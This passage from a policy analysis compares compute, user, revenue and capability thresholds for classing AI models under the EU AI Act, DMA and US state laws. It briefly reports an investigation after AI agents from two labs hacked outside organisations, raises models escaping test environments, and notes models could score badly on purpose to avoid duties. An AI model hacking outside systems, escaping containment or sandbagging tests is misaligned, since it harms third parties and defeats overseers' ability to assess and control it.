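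The figure of 10,000 business users also appears in both laws. Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once it has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The DMA counts only active business users. In the AI Act, reaching the figure satisfies only one of several criteria, and it places a model in the class only if the Commission so decides. Annex XIII gives no figure for end users. These parallels make it plausible that the AI Act's drafters worked from the DMA, but similar wording does not prove it.

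### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office, which supervises these models, spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information and access to models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

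The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but did not name them, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions covered protection against theft of the models, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

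The additional questions imply that the AI Office has at least a working view of which providers have models in the class, but the public knows much less. Neither the Commission's account of its enforcement powers nor its August notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives the number of notifications or mentions any rebuttals or designations. Few designations would be expected even if the system were working well, because a provider that notifies and complies does not need one. Each rebuttal does require a reasoned decision, but there is not yet a public set of cases, like the DMA's first 34 decisions, that shows how the Commission treats rebuttals.

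The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets procedural rules for model evaluations and fines, and gives a provider facing a fine at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. It does not regulate rebuttals or designations under Article 52, so it does not supply the missing deadlines.

A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has campaigned for active enforcement, said only about 35 staff work on enforcement and argued that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A compute threshold helps the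 AI Office do this because it identifies most of those providers without the office having to test every model.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

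A model can pass 10^25 FLOP months before its release, but it is unclear whether the Act's safety duties apply to it then, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission can partly answer this objection with its broad notion of a model, under which an experimental version of a released model is still the same model if both come from one pre-training run. The Commission's case for applying the duties would be weaker for an entirely new model that no customer had yet used. Under the guidelines, providers should notify the Commission before training such a model, but that does not establish that the safety duties already apply to it.

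## Choosing what to measure for AI: compute, users, revenue or capability

User numbers suit the Digital Markets Act because businesses depend more on a platform when more of their customers are on it. For AI models, user numbers are a good measure of only some of the risks. A politically biased model does little harm until millions of people ask it about politics, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if few people use it.

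Lawmakers could sort models by training compute, number of users, developer revenue or tests of what the models can do. Ideally the measure would track the harm at issue, be available before release, be easy to check and hard to game, and stay meaningful for several years, but none of the four meets all these criteria.

| | Compute | Users | Revenue | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the harm? | Roughly, for dangerous capabilities | Yes, for harms from mass use | Barely | Most directly |
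| Available before release? | Yes, as an estimate before training | No | Yes, for firms that already sell something | Only once there is a model to test |
| Easy to check? | With the developer's or cloud company's records | With reports from every company that hosts the model | Yes, from accounts | Only with skilled testers and access to the model |
| Ways to game it | Distillation; more computing at run time | Spreading users over several models | Moving work to a separate company | Training for the test, or scoring badly on purpose |
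| How fast does it age? | Very fast | Slowly | Fast, though this matters less | Fast, as models master the tests |

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute as a measure on several grounds. Models trained with more compute make better predictions, a pattern described by scaling laws, and better prediction tends to bring stronger capabilities. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without learning how the model works. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold usually gets a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers.

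They wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. They did not argue that compute measures risk well. The test results would then help decide which safeguards a model needs. They thought the AI Act mostly works this way already.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any threshold could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper described the existing laws inaccurately and overlooked the limited purpose a threshold should serve.

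Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's view on obsolescence. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that better techniques and data cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three years.

Reasoning models have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. They work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from computation at run time, which training compute excludes. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's larger o1 in early 2025, seems to have been below it too. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion parameters per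 token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts that training at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They still wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. But that small share is also a problem for their proposal. If the estimates are right, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP can perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the count will barely reflect the difference, whether or not regulators include fine-tuning.

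A compute threshold can miss capable models. Including a weak model is a less serious error, because the developer only has to do some testing or submit a rebuttal. Compute is therefore still defensible as a filter, provided that regulators have another way to find the capable models it misses.

Compute is also harder to check from outside than the formula suggests. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but it labelled only nine of the estimates "high-precision". When developers publish too little, it can infer compute from benchmark scores, but this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Unlike the Commission, journalists and researchers can't demand the developer's records.

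### ESM3, a biological model below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the pathogen and turning it into a weapon.

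These are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, as they acknowledge, and other researchers think that today's biological tools add little to the real-world risk. The case for requiring a risk assessment does not depend on settling that dispute, because the purpose of the assessment would be to find out how dangerous the model is.

Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of the smallest version, which anyone can download, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. This is probably too high. With the version's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion training tokens given in the paper, the usual formula yields only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If the lower estimate is right, the version that worries them most is also far below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose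 model.

Lowering the compute thresholds would not be enough to bring a model like ESM3 into the systemic-risk class, because only general-purpose models can enter it. ESM3 works with proteins, so it fails the language test in the Commission's guidelines. The AI Act itself is less clear about whether such a model is general-purpose. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as showing significant generality, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider.

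Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 through the qualitative route and revise the guidelines to match. The Commission could do this without new legislation, but a court might well ask whether a model that only handles proteins performs a "wide range of distinct tasks". They also propose amending the Act so that the Commission can designate specialised models directly, which would take longer but avoid that question.

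### Is 10^25 out of date?

A fixed compute threshold quickly falls behind if the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set level with the largest run would equal only 1/125 of the largest run three years later.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP started below the largest training run, since GPT-4 had already used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold.

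Growth in training compute may slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects run length to reach its useful limit of around nine months in about 2027. If nothing replaces that contribution, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a threshold set at the size of the largest run would still fall to roughly 1/46 of the largest run within three years.

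France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. France has a clear interest in a higher threshold because Epoch AI estimates that two models from the French developer Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both. It would have excluded all but two of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate.

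*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note listed work on the systemic-risk criteria, which would matter more for a model like ESM3, as low priority. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

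The total in December 2026 is therefore probably well above the 33 models that Epoch AI counted. Epoch AI also left out 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Even raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would keep the number down only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

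Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. The AI Act's standard for high-impact capabilities moves as the most advanced models improve, which supports raising it. If the aim is to catch any model that could help with a serious attack, better training techniques support lowering it, because the same ability needs less compute each year. Heim and Koessler noted both pressures and thought the right direction was not obvious. Regulators might reasonably raise the threshold if they learned that models just above it pose little risk, but the growing number of such models adds to regulators' workload without showing that the models are safe.

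The European Commission has noted that, besides changing the figure by delegated act, it could introduce additional thresholds. One option is a threshold of a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Historically, a median of three notable models a year have been that close to the largest run, and Epoch AI's central projection for 2030 is 11. Such a threshold would keep the workload manageable, but a developer would need to know its rivals' compute to predict whether its own model would qualify.

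### Counting users

The AI Act's recitals link systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure reach. They were mainly concerned with biases that hardly matter in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. They considered these risks less severe than those from the most capable models, but almost certainly present already.

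Röttger and colleagues would count people who interact with a model directly, but not those who only read an article it generated. Each company that offers access to a model, including companies hosting someone else's, would report how many users sent it more than a set number of requests that month. The Commission would add up the reported numbers for each model. They expected that companies with thousands of users would have to report, but that reach would count towards systemic risk only for models with millions of users.

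If an app with two million users sends all its requests to a model through one account, the model's developer sees one user, so the app's owner has to report the two million. Someone who uses the same model through three apps counts three times. Röttger and colleagues thought the overall effect of double counting would be negligible, but this seems optimistic now that companies build the same few models into so many products. They also left open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the reports.

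A developer could also divide its users among several separately trained models to keep each below the user threshold. And a user count comes too late for the most dangerous capabilities, because a model has no public users before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the AI Act may cover models never released publicly. User numbers would therefore work best as a second trigger, for widely used models that fall below the compute threshold.

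### Could a chatbot provider become a gatekeeper?

The DMA already has user thresholds, so it might offer a ready-made way to regulate popular chatbots. Take as an example a hypothetical provider worth €300 billion, with €3 billion of EU turnover and 90 million monthly users across the EU in each of the last three years. Its turnover is too low, but its value is four times the €75 billion alternative, which an unlisted company can meet with an equivalent fair value. It also has twice the required number of end users.

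The difficulty is that chatbots are not on the list of core platform services. The provider's chatbot might still fit one of two existing categories:

- **Virtual assistant.** The DMA defines this as software that handles requests and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot that books hotels through outside apps could qualify, while one that only answers questions probably would not. The business users would be the developers who connected their software to it, and there might be fewer than 10,000.
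- **Search engine.** A chatbot that searches the whole web might qualify, and like other search engines it would then pass the business-user threshold easily.

The choice of category could therefore decide the outcome for the same chatbot with the same users. If neither category fits, the Commission can investigate whether to add one, but doing so requires a new law.

The DMA High Level Group, a forum of EU digital regulators, issued its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. The paper describes AI assistants and chatbots as increasingly important gateways to end users. The group thought the DMA could already affect AI that gatekeepers build into their designated services, but wanted clarification of how far the law covers AI services and how its duties would apply. It recommended closer cooperation between regulators and did not propose a new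 category.

For now, Google's use of AI in its search engine can fall under the DMA, while an independent chatbot with as many users may not. This difference is defensible if the chatbot is challenging Google, since designating it could protect Google from competition. It becomes harder to defend if businesses come to depend on the chatbot to reach their customers.

Designation under the DMA would address only part of the problem. It might stop a provider from favouring its own shopping service in a chatbot's answers, but the DMA does not require providers to test whether their models can help with a cyberattack.

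### Revenue and the firm as a whole

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both compute and revenue. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

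Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A revenue threshold is mainly useful for exempting firms that could not afford to comply, and for that purpose it matters less if the threshold becomes outdated. Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI revenue was growing about threefold a year, so a fixed threshold could fall 27-fold relative to the leading firms' revenue in three years. But the cost of writing a safety framework does not triple every year, and a firm with $500 million in revenue could presumably still afford one.

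This approach can miss capable developers that have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. An efficient developer like DeepSeek or a specialised one like EvolutionaryScale, which made ESM3, could fall below both the revenue and the compute thresholds. The DMA's market-value alternative partly avoids this problem.

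Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers, instead of individual models by compute, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The trigger could be, for example, how much a developer spends on AI research and development. The rules could then cover how a firm protects its secrets and uses its models internally, as well as what it releases.

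A spending threshold would catch a well-funded laboratory with no sales, and would not need recalculating whenever a developer found a new way to train models. It would still miss DeepSeek or EvolutionaryScale if their spending fell below it. It would also become outdated, because training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The strongest reason to look at the whole firm is that some risks, such as the theft of an unreleased model, depend on how the firm operates and may arise before anyone outside has used the model.

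### Measuring capability directly

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the harm at issue. A test of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen would apply equally to a huge chatbot and a small protein model. Heim and Koessler considered capability a better proxy for risk than compute, but thought tests were too difficult, and available too late, to serve as a first filter. Someone has to decide which models to test, and no one can test a model until it has been trained.

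Developers want high test scores when advertising a model, but a capability threshold would also give them a reason to score low, to avoid extra duties. A developer could test its model without tools or put little effort into drawing out its best performance. A regulator can run its own tests, but it would need enough staff and access to do them properly, which is hard to arrange for every model on the market.

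In late 2026 OpenAI suggested a simpler yardstick. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

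Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. If it assigned every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training efficiency, because a more efficient method lowers a model's perplexity even when compute stays the same. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast perplexity before training. But models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would need a common unit, such as characters. It would also need test texts that no model had seen in training.

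Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. For example, a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which would let them keep adding capabilities without approaching the limit.
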